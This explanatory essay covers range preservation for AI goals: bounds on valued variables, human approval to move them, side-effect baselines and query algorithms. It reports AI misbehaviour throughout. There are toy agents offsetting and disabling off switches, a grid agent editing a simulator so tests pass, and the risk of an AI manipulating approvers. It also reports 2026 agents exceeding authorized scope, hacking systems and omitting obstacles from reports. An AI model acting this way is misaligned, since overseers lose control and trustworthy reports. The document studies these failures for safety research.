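# Human approval as the way to widen the ranges an AI must preserve

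## Why an AI might keep valued variables in range, and why a bound may need to move

An AI system that plans its own actions needs a goal, and people are bad at specifying goals completely. Some AI safety researchers therefore look for ways to limit the damage when a goal leaves something out. One proposal, range preservation, requires the AI to keep the things people care about within the range of values those things have now, whatever its task.

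A *valued variable* is a measurable feature of the world that people care about, such as lifespan, population or privacy. Its *range* is the span of values it may take, from a lower *bound* *l* to an upper bound *u*. The AI may choose only actions that keep *l* ≤ *v* ≤ *u* for every valued variable, where *v* is the variable's value. *Approval*, or authorization, is a human decision that permits the AI to act as if a named bound had moved, for example by treating the upper bound on lifespan as 150 years instead of 120.

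Nobody appears to have deployed a system built on the whole design. The case for it starts from a simple observation about optimization.

### Why optimizers push things to extremes

In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the fear of intelligent machines is misdirected (Lanier, 2014). In his view, if cheap killer drones ever fill the sky, the drones are the problem, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm send them out. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, replied in *Of myths and moonshine* that the danger lies in the objective (Russell, 2014). When a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution,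 as King Midas did when he got his wish for gold.

Changing a variable that the objective omits doesn't lower the optimizer's score, so the optimizer will give up any amount of that variable for a tiny gain in one that the objective includes. For example, a railway scheduler that scores only punctuality does very well if its trains never stop for passengers.

Russell wrote "often", and the word leaves a gap. How often, and how bad does it get?

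### When an incomplete goal costs everything

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's objective includes only *J* < *L* of these attributes, and the AI keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

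Their example is a recommendation feed. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Under the scarcity condition, the squares of these four numbers can sum to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the objective includes only those two. As the system optimizes this objective, the sum of all four rises, levels off and then drops.

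Suppose the feed starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 3, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, a total of 18. The best possible state has all four at 5, a total of 20. An AI that maximizes revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. It passes through states with higher totals on the way but doesn't stop at them.

A fall in total utility from 18 to 14 is not catastrophic. For total utility to fall below any given level, two conditions must hold in the model. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must have a very low floor, so that the outcome is terrible well before the attribute reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the first condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that every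 incomplete objective in their model is ruinous once the floor is low enough.

The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the AI's objective among those a person would still find acceptable. From there, the AI can raise the score again by taking a little more from an attribute the objective leaves out and using it to increase one the objective includes. The highest scores therefore all lie outside the acceptable region, and an AI that keeps raising its score has to leave that region. Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough for the proof to apply. For example, a person might accept some lost diversity for the first units of revenue but not for the thousandth.

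### Two remedies, and the two together

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two solutions. In one, the AI still pursues its short list of attributes but must hold every other attribute exactly where it was. Any gain in the listed attributes is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. They concede that this is hard to build, since there are many attributes to protect and nobody has a full list of them.

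The other remedy is regular human review. At set intervals, a person looks at what has happened and either gives the AI a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the AI off. Review alone guarantees nothing, because an AI could ruin an attribute missing from its objective for a tiny gain before the first check. Against the worst possible AI, the person's best move is therefore to switch it off immediately. Review is more useful if the AI wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. The person can then list the attributes that matter most at the margin, let the AI improve those a little, and revise the list. Each round helps, provided the AI moves slowly compared with the time people need to react.

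In the model, combining the two remedies reaches the best state, while either one alone may not. In each round the person releases two attributes, the one where a small increase would help most and the one where a small decrease would hurt least, and the AI holds the rest fixed. In the feed example, the person first lets the AI trade well-being (7) against revenue (2). Both settle at about 5.2, and the total rises from 18 to 19.5. The person then releases diversity and engagement, which both settle at 4.7, bringing the total very close to 20.

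Range preservation with approval looks a lot like this combination. The AI protects everything by default, and people release particular variables when they see a reason to. But a range is looser than a freeze, and the guarantee does not survive the loosening. Here is the same feed under four different rules, with no human intervention:

| Rule for diversity and well-being | Final revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Total (start: 18) |
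|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Neither may fall below 2 | 6.8, 6.8, 2, 2 | 17.6 |
| Neither may fall below 4 | 5.8, 5.8, 4, 4 | 19.7 |
| Neither may change | 2.7, 2.7, 6, 7 | 18.5 |

A well-placed range is better than freezing a variable because it leaves room for worthwhile trades. But if the bounds are badly placed, the optimizer moves the variable straight to the lower bound and keeps it there, leaving people worse off than before the AI arrived. How well the range limits that loss depends on where the bounds lie, and nobody chose the variable's present spread for this purpose.

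The model also gives no support for upper bounds on things people want. More is always better in it, so a ceiling on lifespan would be pure waste. Arguments for ceilings have to come from what the model leaves out. Measured lifespan is not the same as a life worth having, and an AI that makes measured lifespan very long may do it by means nobody wanted. A ceiling also helps to protect variables that no one thought to list, because an AI that can gain only so much has less reason to strip resources from elsewhere. Both are decent arguments for caution, but they give no reason to think that the present maximum is the right one.

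### A harsher result from 2026

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to convey about human preferences before a very capable agent could safely maximize a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, where an outcome is a whole future history. The designer has to convey enough to pick out a safe outcome and, since any particular outcome is probably out of reach, a long series of fallbacks as well. Marklund et al. prove a lower bound of roughly the information needed to specify one outcome multiplied by the number of fallbacks. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that there might be millions or billions of fallbacks.

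Marklund and colleagues also describe how the failure might look. A utility company has an agent run the code for its power grid and rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when a reading crosses a threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could close this loophole once it knew about it, but they argue that there are too many such loopholes to list beforehand.

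If the ranges an AI must preserve concern only outcomes and nobody ever revises them, they are part of a fixed objective, and the theorem covers them wherever its assumptions hold. The proof assumes that the desirability of different outcomes is independent or, in a milder version, independent between clusters of similar outcomes. Under that assumption, learning that today's world is tolerable reveals nothing about a world outside its cluster. Range preservation assumes instead that worlds whose valued variables stay near their present values are mostly tolerable too. The theorem doesn't refute this, but it does show how much the design depends on it.

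The 2026 paper adds little about the human role. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it useful as well as safe, and they suggest that continually updating the objective might do better. They leave to future work whether, and under what conditions, updating can avert catastrophe. The 2021 guarantee for human revision still holds, but only within its own model.

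### The trouble with ageing

Suppose somebody asks such an AI to end ageing. A strict rule would allow death from old age, which is well within the current range of human experience, but not a life of 300 years. The AI would have to refuse or find a treatment that works only up to the age some people already reach. A rule meant to stop machines from doing monstrous things to human life would then also block something that many people would call the best thing a machine could do.

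A careless version of the rule could lead an AI to cause harm, not just to refuse a task. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an older warning about AI systems built to leave few side effects. Such a system, told to cure cancer, might do so and then kill enough people to bring the death rate back to its old level. A rule that protects the death rate without regard to why it matters encourages this behavior.

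One response is to accept the loss. The AI does ordinary work inside the ranges and leaves ending ageing to human researchers, whom the rule does not bind. This response is stronger than it first seems, because the rule stays simple, nobody can talk the AI out of it, and humans could still end ageing, though more slowly. But people would die in the meantime, and the rule would also block every other unprecedented improvement, since each takes some variable out of its range. Owners of a system this limited would be constantly tempted to switch to a competitor's system with no such rule.

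Designers could instead write the exceptions in advance, such as "no upper bound on lifespan". But that exception would leave the optimizer with an unbounded variable, which the design is meant to prevent, so it needs conditions. The treatment must leave people healthy, they must want it, and births must be addressed if nobody is dying. Each condition is more goal specification that the designers have to write before anyone has seen the treatment. That might be fine for a few well-understood cases. As a general method, it requires designers to list the ways to go wrong before they occur, which is the problem Marklund and colleagues describe.

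The third option is to let people move the bound when the question comes up. Its appeal is that nobody has to describe a good future in full. People consider one proposed change with the treatment in front of them, and if they turn out to be wrong, the bounds they didn't touch stay in force. They can also change their minds about what matters. Q Home's post holds that people care only about variables they could in principle comprehend or optimize. The commenter TsviBT objected that human values are provisional. On this view, friendship is attachment to another mind that one never fully grasps and that can always surprise. If that is right, people's values are still changing, and a range measured today will go out of date unless the design allows it to be revised.

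### Four doubts

Requiring human approval puts a lot of responsibility on the people who give it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes that responsibility easy for the human to meet.

That person sees everything that has happened and answers freely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the AI must not hinder the person's ability to revise the objective. But a real AI that works better with a wider bound has a reason to get the bound widened. It may find manipulating the approver easier than making a good case, and approval obtained that way protects nobody.

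The model also includes only one person. A bound on lifespan affects everyone alive and many people not yet born, and they disagree. Somebody has to decide whose approval counts, and whether one group's approval can bind another group that refused.

The modelled person also replies at every interval, whereas real institutions stall. If no answer comes, or if too many people hold a veto, the old bound stays in place. In the case of ageing, that means people keep dying while the question remains undecided.

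The last and most serious doubt is that people may still have to describe human values accurately, which range preservation was supposed to make unnecessary. At each round, the person in the model knows which attributes matter most at the margin and can write an objective that weighs the released ones correctly. That is already an accurate description of human values, at least for small steps. Real approvers may also need such a description before they can safely say yes.

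## What the constraint binds and what an approval changes

Written out for many variables over time, with *x*ᵢ(*t*) as the value of variable *i* at time *t*, the range rule requires that at every future time

*l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *u*ᵢ

An approval changes *l*ᵢ or *u*ᵢ for one or more variables, but does not change *x*ᵢ. For example, raising the upper limit on lifespan permits some plans that the constraint had ruled out, but does not itself lengthen anyone's life.

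The inequality does not specify who moves the variable. Suppose a human laboratory is about to cure ageing with no help from the AI. If the AI has to keep the world in range, it must stop the laboratory until people approve the change, but if it has to limit only its own effects, it can leave the laboratory alone.

The second reading is much harder to write down, but it looks like the obvious choice because hardly anyone wants a machine that polices human science.

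### Writing down "only its own effects"

To know what the AI has caused, a designer needs a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with what actually happens. Call the baseline value of the variable *b*ᵢ(*t*). The rule about the AI's own effects is then

min(*l*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ(*t*)) ≤ *x*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ max(*u*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ(*t*))

The range widens to include whatever would have happened anyway. If the laboratory would have extended the longest human life to 150 years on its own, the AI's upper limit is also 150, and the AI has no duty to intervene.

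The AI is still allowed to intervene, though. A maximum lifespan of 120 is well inside the widened range, so the AI could take the laboratory's computers for another use without breaking the rule. If people want research to be free of that kind of interference, the freedom to do research has to be one of the valued variables, with its own minimum.

Everything else depends on the baseline, *b*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind compared three ways to choose it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They used penalties where range preservation uses hard limits, so an agent loses reward in proportion to how far the world has departed from the baseline. They calculated one measure of departure, relative reachability, by working out how much harder the agent had made it to reach each possible state of the world than it would be from the baseline, then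 averaging the losses.

One reason to avoid hard limits is that a robot that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, however much its owner wants one, because it can't unbreak the eggs. A penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh the damage. Range preservation with approval keeps the hard limit but lets people decide whether the omelette is worth the eggs and permit the robot to break them.

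The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the AI began work. For range preservation, this baseline defeats the second reading because the starting value normally lies inside the range. Stretching the range to include that value then changes nothing, and the AI must again keep the whole world in range.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the effect. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Under a relative reachability penalty with the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty, which was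 meant as a safety measure, had caused the interference.

The same objection applies to a whitelist, which lists the changes an agent may make and counts every other change against the agent. Unless only changes the agent caused are counted, it has a reason to stop everyone else from making unlisted changes.

The second baseline, *inaction*, is the world that would have existed if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has nothing to prevent, and in the experiment it no longer interfered.

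In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later turned this into a formal test. The test removes the agent's task and leaves only the safety term. If any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an *interference incentive*, because it would act on the world even with no task to do. They also built a safety term that passes the test, which credits the agent for keeping a future task achievable only if the task would also have been achievable after following the baseline policy. They proved that in a deterministic world, no policy scores higher than the baseline under this term.

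The stretched range passes a similar test, because an AI that follows its baseline produces *x* = *b*, which always satisfies the rule. An AI without a task can therefore do nothing. Under the unstretched rule, doing nothing becomes a violation as soon as the laboratory succeeds.

However, doing nothing can be a very poor standard. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and the 2018 paper points out that the agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem would arise in range preservation with an AI that already runs a hospital's ventilators. If it stopped, patients would die, so the floor under survival falls to that level, and the rule no longer protects the patients from the AI. A better baseline would be "keep the ventilators running as usual", but somebody has to write such a baseline for each job. The 2020 paper assumes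 that the designer already has a baseline policy and leaves open how to choose one.

### When people react to the AI

Even a good inaction baseline gives bad results when people respond to what the AI does. If the AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died, she may go back to work, have two children and start a company. None of that happens in the baseline, so all of it counts as the AI's effect. An AI that had to keep her world close to the baseline would do best to cure her and then keep her sedated. A range allows more change, since a few extra children don't bring population anywhere near a bound, though the children of a billion patients might.

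People want to be free to act in a world that includes the AI, but the inaction baseline protects only what they would have done without the AI.

davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) contains one proposed answer. Its author, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, wants to penalize an AI for any divergence between the path the world takes and the path of the status quo, in which no powerful AI system acts at all. That is a different baseline from one in which *this* AI does nothing. With ten AIs in the world, each could treat the effects of the other nine as things that would have happened anyway.

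As davidad notes, such a penalty by default gives the AI an incentive to take control of irrelevant variables and steer them along the path it predicted. His remedy is to give the AI *Knightian* uncertainty about human decisions, which means that it doesn't assign probabilities to what people might do. It considers many possibilities and tries to limit the largest divergence among them.

The reasoning seems to be that the easiest way for the AI to stay near the status quo is to leave people alone. If it forces them down the path it expects, the worst-case divergence is large, because in at least one of the possibilities they would have chosen something else. If it leaves them alone, they do whatever they would have done, and the divergence is small in every case.

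The AI has to consider the worst case because otherwise it could choose the most convenient possibility. For example, it could argue that human scientists might have cured ageing by 2060, so curing ageing would not be a departure from the status quo. Under the worst-case rule, it must also consider that the scientists might fail, in which case its cure would be a very large departure and would need approval.

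A commenter on the post asked how davidad would define divergence. Anything an AI does has countless small effects on the future, and a useful definition has to allow those while ruling out, say, propaganda. The replies didn't supply one. Range preservation offers part of a definition, since it counts only valued variables and ignores movement inside their ranges. But it protects only the variables on the list, so it doesn't rule out propaganda unless someone has listed people's ability to make up their own minds.

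### Offsetting

An AI that must hold the death rate steady could also cure cancer and then kill enough people to restore the old rate. AI safety researchers call this kind of behavior *offsetting*. The AI could refuse the task instead, but a large reward for the cure would give it a reason to cause the other deaths.

Krakovna and colleagues reproduced a harmless version in 2018, in which a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. With an inaction baseline and most of the penalties they tried, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurred a penalty at every step while the vase was intact.

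Using ranges reduces the problem of offsetting but doesn't remove it. Saving a million lives a year pushes few variables to their limits, and an AI has nothing to offset while every variable stays within its range. The AI starts offsetting when a success pushes a locked variable to its limit, which is also when approval is most likely to be in question.

The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares the world with what it would have been if the AI had skipped only its latest action. Each change counts once, when the AI makes it, and then becomes part of the baseline. In the vase experiment, this baseline removed offsetting under every penalty.

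For slow variables like lifespan, though, the simple form of this baseline doesn't work. A person who receives a treatment at 60 won't pass 120 for another 60 years. By then her long life is part of the baseline, and no single action will have pushed the maximum past its bound, so an AI could treat everyone on Earth without ever needing approval.

The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it, and to penalize the AI for any later difference. The 2020 paper describes a case this misses. An agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing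 the door. If the comparison runs from the beginning of the task, the vase stays intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

In the 2018 paper, stepwise inaction was among the best performers, but in the 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the baseline from the start. Both sets of experiments used toy worlds and penalties, so they are weak evidence of how often a real system would offset anything. They do show why choosing a baseline is awkward. Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase both bring the world back toward the baseline, and the baseline alone contains no information about which action people want.

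Once people have approved a cure, designers can add the cure and its accepted consequences to the baseline, so that the AI has no reason to undo them. They can leave everything else out, so that the AI still has to close the door. For this to work, the approval has to change *b* as well as *u*, which requires deciding which consequences are accepted.

### Why lifespan can't move alone

Population shows how quickly the consequences spread. In a *stationary* population, where births, deaths and ages hold steady from year to year,

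population = births per year × life expectancy

Each person counts toward the total for as many years as they live, so 130 million births a year and an average life of 73 years, both close to today's world figures, give about 9.5 billion people. The actual population is lower because it isn't stationary yet.

If life expectancy rises to 150 and births stay at their present number, the population eventually reaches 19.5 billion. If people have approved the longer lives but kept the population locked at 9.5 billion, births have to fall to about 63 million a year, less than half the present number. Nobody approved that drop, but an AI that follows the approval literally would have to cause it, refuse to use the treatment widely, or offset the longer lives with other deaths.

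The constraint would be tightest during the transition, which the long-run figure doesn't show. In the new stationary state, each woman would still have about two children, as in any stationary population, and there would be fewer people of each age. But to hold the total constant until then, births would have to match deaths every year. Very few people would be dying soon after an effective treatment arrived, so for a time there could be almost no births.

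Locking births as well doesn't help. Suppose the AI must keep births at 120 million or more a year and population at 10.5 billion or less. In a stationary population, life expectancy equals population divided by births, so it can be at most 87.5 years, even if people have approved 150.

The alternative is to let the population grow, and it could soon reach the old limit. If the treatment stopped nearly all deaths at once, 130 million births a year would raise the population from 9.5 to 10.5 billion in under eight years.

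Lifespan, births and population are therefore *linked variables*: any two determine the third. A grant, the content of an approval, has to cover enough of a linked set for the change to be possible by a route people accept. Population is the easy case because a simple formula links it to the other two. Pensions, housing and the age of people in power also depend on lifespan, but no trusted formula describes how. The AI may well have to work out which other bounds a request will affect before it can decide which to ask about.

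### What a grant has to contain

For the treatment against ageing, a workable grant might look like this.

| Part of the grant | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Life expectancy, longest life and population | The AI pays for longer lives with fewer births |
| New bounds | 150 years for both measures of lifespan; 19.5 billion people | The AI treats the variable as unlimited |
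| People covered | Adults who ask for the treatment | The AI treats people who refused |
| Means | The treatment that the approvers reviewed | Any method that reaches the number is acceptable |
| Duration | New treatments for five years | The permission outlives the reasons for it |
| Conditions for withdrawal | New treatments stop if serious illness among patients passes an agreed rate | Nobody knows what would end the permission |

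The variables row lists two measures of lifespan because one can change without the other. A treatment that works for a thousand people could raise the longest lifespan to 150 years and leave life expectancy at 73.

The means should have their own row because a bound describes only a result. An AI could raise life expectancy by curing disease or by confining everybody to a padded room. davidad makes the related point that a goal's score should cover the whole path, including the AI's actions, since otherwise the ends may always justify the means.

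He also prefers a shutdown timer to a shutdown button, because a timer gives people regular occasions to change course. A time limit on a permission does the same. When the permission expires, the AI has to stop unless people renew it, so nobody has to persuade the AI to give it up. Expiry doesn't undo any changes the AI has already made to the patients.

### Effects that people cannot take back

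Suppose people approve the treatment, and decades later some patients are 130. A serious problem then appears, and the approvers withdraw their approval. If withdrawal simply restores the old ceiling of 120, those patients put the world out of range. An AI with a duty to keep the world in range would then have a reason to want them dead. An inaction baseline that runs from the start would not protect them either, because without the AI they would have died years ago.

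When an approval is withdrawn, therefore, new treatments must stop and the baseline must be reset to the world as it is that day, including the living patients, rather than to the old numbers. Likewise, if a higher population bound is withdrawn, the new baseline must include the children born while it was in force.

How easily the approvers can revoke a grant also depends on the form of the treatment. They can't undo a single injection with permanent effects. They can reconsider a yearly dose every year, but patients who depend on it may die if the doses stop. Making the grant easier to revoke therefore makes the patients' lives less secure, and the approvers should state in the grant who bears that risk.

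The 2018 experiments show why a blanket ban on irreversible effects works badly. In one, an agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. Any push is irreversible in the strict sense, but a push into a corner leaves the box stuck for good, while a push to the side leaves it movable. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was already at its maximum after either push, so the agent took the short route and jammed the box into the corner. With a penalty based on relative reachability, which counts how many states become unreachable, the agent took the longer, safer route. A grant should therefore state how much the AI may make permanent, and for how many people, before anyone reviews the results. A series of small grants is one way to do this, though it gives whoever proposes them a new kind of influence.

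Withdrawing an approval also requires that the AI leave the means of withdrawal intact. In another of the 2018 tests, an agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it when their penalty counted only losses of options, but not when it counted gains as well. In the vase experiment, however, every penalty that counted changes in both directions led to offsetting with that same baseline. A range with a floor and a ceiling also limits change in both directions.

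### Whether current systems keep to the scope people give them

All of this assumes that an AI will treat the terms of a grant as binding. Nobody has tested that with bounds on lifespan or population. The nearest evidence comes from agents that carry out long computer tasks within an *authorized scope*, meaning the systems and actions a user has allowed. The results from 2026 were mixed.

In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI then built an evaluation based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its target. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for OpenAI's September flagship model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while the new model did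 so 0% of the time.

However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. But a model that scores a perfect zero on one test of scope and gets worse on another hasn't learned to stay in scope generally.

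OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. In testing, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance between persistence and asking for permission was difficult to find. A bound creates the same tension, because an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may treat the limit of its permission as another obstacle.

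Narrow training seems to help. In November OpenAI released a model for security research, which *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI tested it on hard assignments surrounded by easily attacked services that were out of bounds. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that the model left its scope in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the scope in this field is a list of permitted targets, which is a clearer boundary than "adults who ask for the treatment". Even at 0.07%, a million runs would produce about 700 violations.

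GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarizes the safety document OpenAI published with it. When reporting on its work, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met, and in early tests it was worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated, which makes a clean result on a scope test harder to trust. OpenAI doesn't rely only on the models following their rules, because it has built Control Room, a central system that monitors what they are doing and can stop them.

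The same month, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that count, and OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and internal systems.

When people can withdraw an approval, the reporting failures may matter more than the breaches. The approvers can act on a condition such as "stop if too many patients fall ill" only if they learn that patients are falling ill, and the AI running the treatment may be the first to detect it.

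## Choosing which bounds to ask about

An AI that needs a bound moved has to pick a few questions to ask people. It could ask about every valued variable on its list, but thirty variables would mean thirty decisions. If each one needs a referendum or an act of parliament, a treatment for ageing will wait a long time. An AI that never asks stays inside the present ranges forever. The choice of questions matters because a bad one uses up people's patience and leaves the AI no better off.

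Zhang, Durfee and Singh, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, wrote the closest existing algorithms for making this choice. Their 2018 paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, covers an agent that already has a permitted way to do its task and may ask one question to find a better way. Their 2020 paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers an agent that has no permitted way to do its task and must keep asking until it finds one or establishes that there is none. Their examples involve carpets and doors, but most of the reasoning carries over to lifespan and population.

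### Treating unknown as locked

A *feature* in this work is a property of the world that the agent might change, such as whether a door is open. The agent knows it may change the *free* features and must never change the *locked* ones. Nobody has told it whether it may change the *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until a person says otherwise.

In the main example, a robot must turn off a switch in the far corner of a building as quickly as possible. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The robot could instead go through a room, where it would either push one of two boxes aside or take a longer path around them. It would then have to open a door to reach the switch. The owner has said nothing about the carpet, the boxes or the door, so the robot isn't allowed to touch any of them yet.

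To find the best permitted plan, the agent solves a *linear program*, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less, and let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for doing so. The agent chooses *x* to maximize

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to two constraints. For every state *s*′,

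Σₐ *x*(*s*′, *a*) = γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + [*s*′ = *s*₀]

and, for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value,

*x*(*s*, *a*) = 0

The equation with *T* ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it gets there. *T* is the probability of moving from one state to another, γ is the discount on later visits, and the bracket equals 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The last line is the safety rule, which excludes every plan that could enter a forbidden state.

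Under range preservation, a state is forbidden if any valued variable is outside its range. Approving a wider range permits some of these states. This can't lower the agent's maximum score and may raise it, so an agent that can influence people's answers has a reason to do so.

A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of dirtying the carpet violates the rule, just as a plan certain to dirty it does. Hardly any medical treatment could meet such a standard. For uncertain worlds, Zhang and colleagues suggest a looser version that limits how often the agent can expect to be in a forbidden state, but somebody has to choose the limit.

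### Leaving out the questions that can't matter

Every possible set of answers has a best plan. Zhang and colleagues call these plans *dominating policies*. An unknown feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it. The carpet, the two boxes and the door are relevant. The building also contains a third box and another door, but the robot's best plan would leave them alone whatever the owner said, so asking about them would be a waste of time.

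Ten unknown features have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and working out the best plan for each would be slow. The algorithm therefore builds a list of relevant features as it plans. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and the best plan dirties the carpet. Then it locks the carpet and plans again, which adds a box and the door to the list. It keeps locking combinations of the listed features and replanning until no new ones appear. It skips any combination for which it already has the best plan, which in the robot's case removes 11 of the 16 combinations of relevant features.

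An AI with thirty valued variables could use the same method to shorten its list. If none of its best plans for treating ageing would take privacy out of range, it doesn't need to ask about privacy.

### The least regrettable question

Suppose now that people will consider one question about at most *k* features. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the agent's best permitted plan after it has asked about the features in *q*, if people would in fact accept changes to the features in *c*. The *maximum regret* of the question is

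MR(*q*) = max [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

where the maximum covers every other question *q*′ the agent could have asked and every possible *c*. It is the most the agent could lose by asking this question instead of a better one. The *minimax-regret* question is the one for which that loss is smallest.

For example, suppose an AI has a permitted plan worth 2. Plan A is worth 10 but needs one bound moved, and plan B is worth 7 but needs a different bound moved. People will consider only one of the two bounds.

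| Bounds people would approve | Value if the AI asks about A | Value if the AI asks about B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Only A's | 10 | 2 |
| Only B's | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

If the AI asks about A, the worst case is that people would have approved only B's bound. The AI then gets 2 when it could have had 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about B, the worst case is that people would have approved only A's bound, and the regret is 8. The AI asks about A because its worst-case regret is smaller.

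A simpler worst-case rule, *maximin*, picks the option with the best worst outcome. It can't choose between the two questions here, because both leave the AI with 2 if people refuse. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) compared the two rules for learning a user's preferences through yes-or-no questions. In one test, a program had to share computing resources between two servers without knowing how much each allocation was worth. It could ask about 900 combinations of situation and action. Questions chosen by regret brought the program close to the best possible policy after about 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. Questions chosen by maximin covered 68% and gave worse results.

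In another of their tests, on randomly generated problems, the regret-based method found provably optimal policies while about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the user's preferences remained. This is encouraging for range preservation because it shows that an agent can sometimes act well without fully knowing what people want.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 6 by 6 squares. The robot could move up, right or diagonally between the two, and had to reach a switch in the opposite corner. Ten randomly chosen squares had carpets, and the robot didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing a bare square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. Two edges of the grid never had carpets, which guaranteed at least one permitted route. Before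 moving, the robot could ask one question about *k* carpets.

Across 1,500 trials, the algorithm always found a minimax-regret question, as did an exhaustive search, but the algorithm took much less computing time than the search when *k* was large. A greedy method, which builds up the question one plan at a time, did well when *k* was small but fell behind the algorithm as *k* increased. The gap between them was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the question covered nearly every carpet, the choice of method made little difference.

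The algorithm does what its designers claim, at least on small grids, but this doesn't settle whether minimax regret is the right objective.

### Likely answers

Suppose the AI has reason to think that people would approve plan A's bound with probability 0.05 and plan B's with probability 0.9. The expected gain is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 from asking about A and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from asking about B. This reverses the earlier choice, and A would become the better one to ask about only if its chance of approval were above about 56%.

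Minimax regret ignores how likely people are to approve each request, so it favors big requests. This is a serious fault if the AI can ask only a few questions. It might use its only question to ask about a lifespan of 1,000 years, which nobody would approve, when people would happily have agreed to 130.

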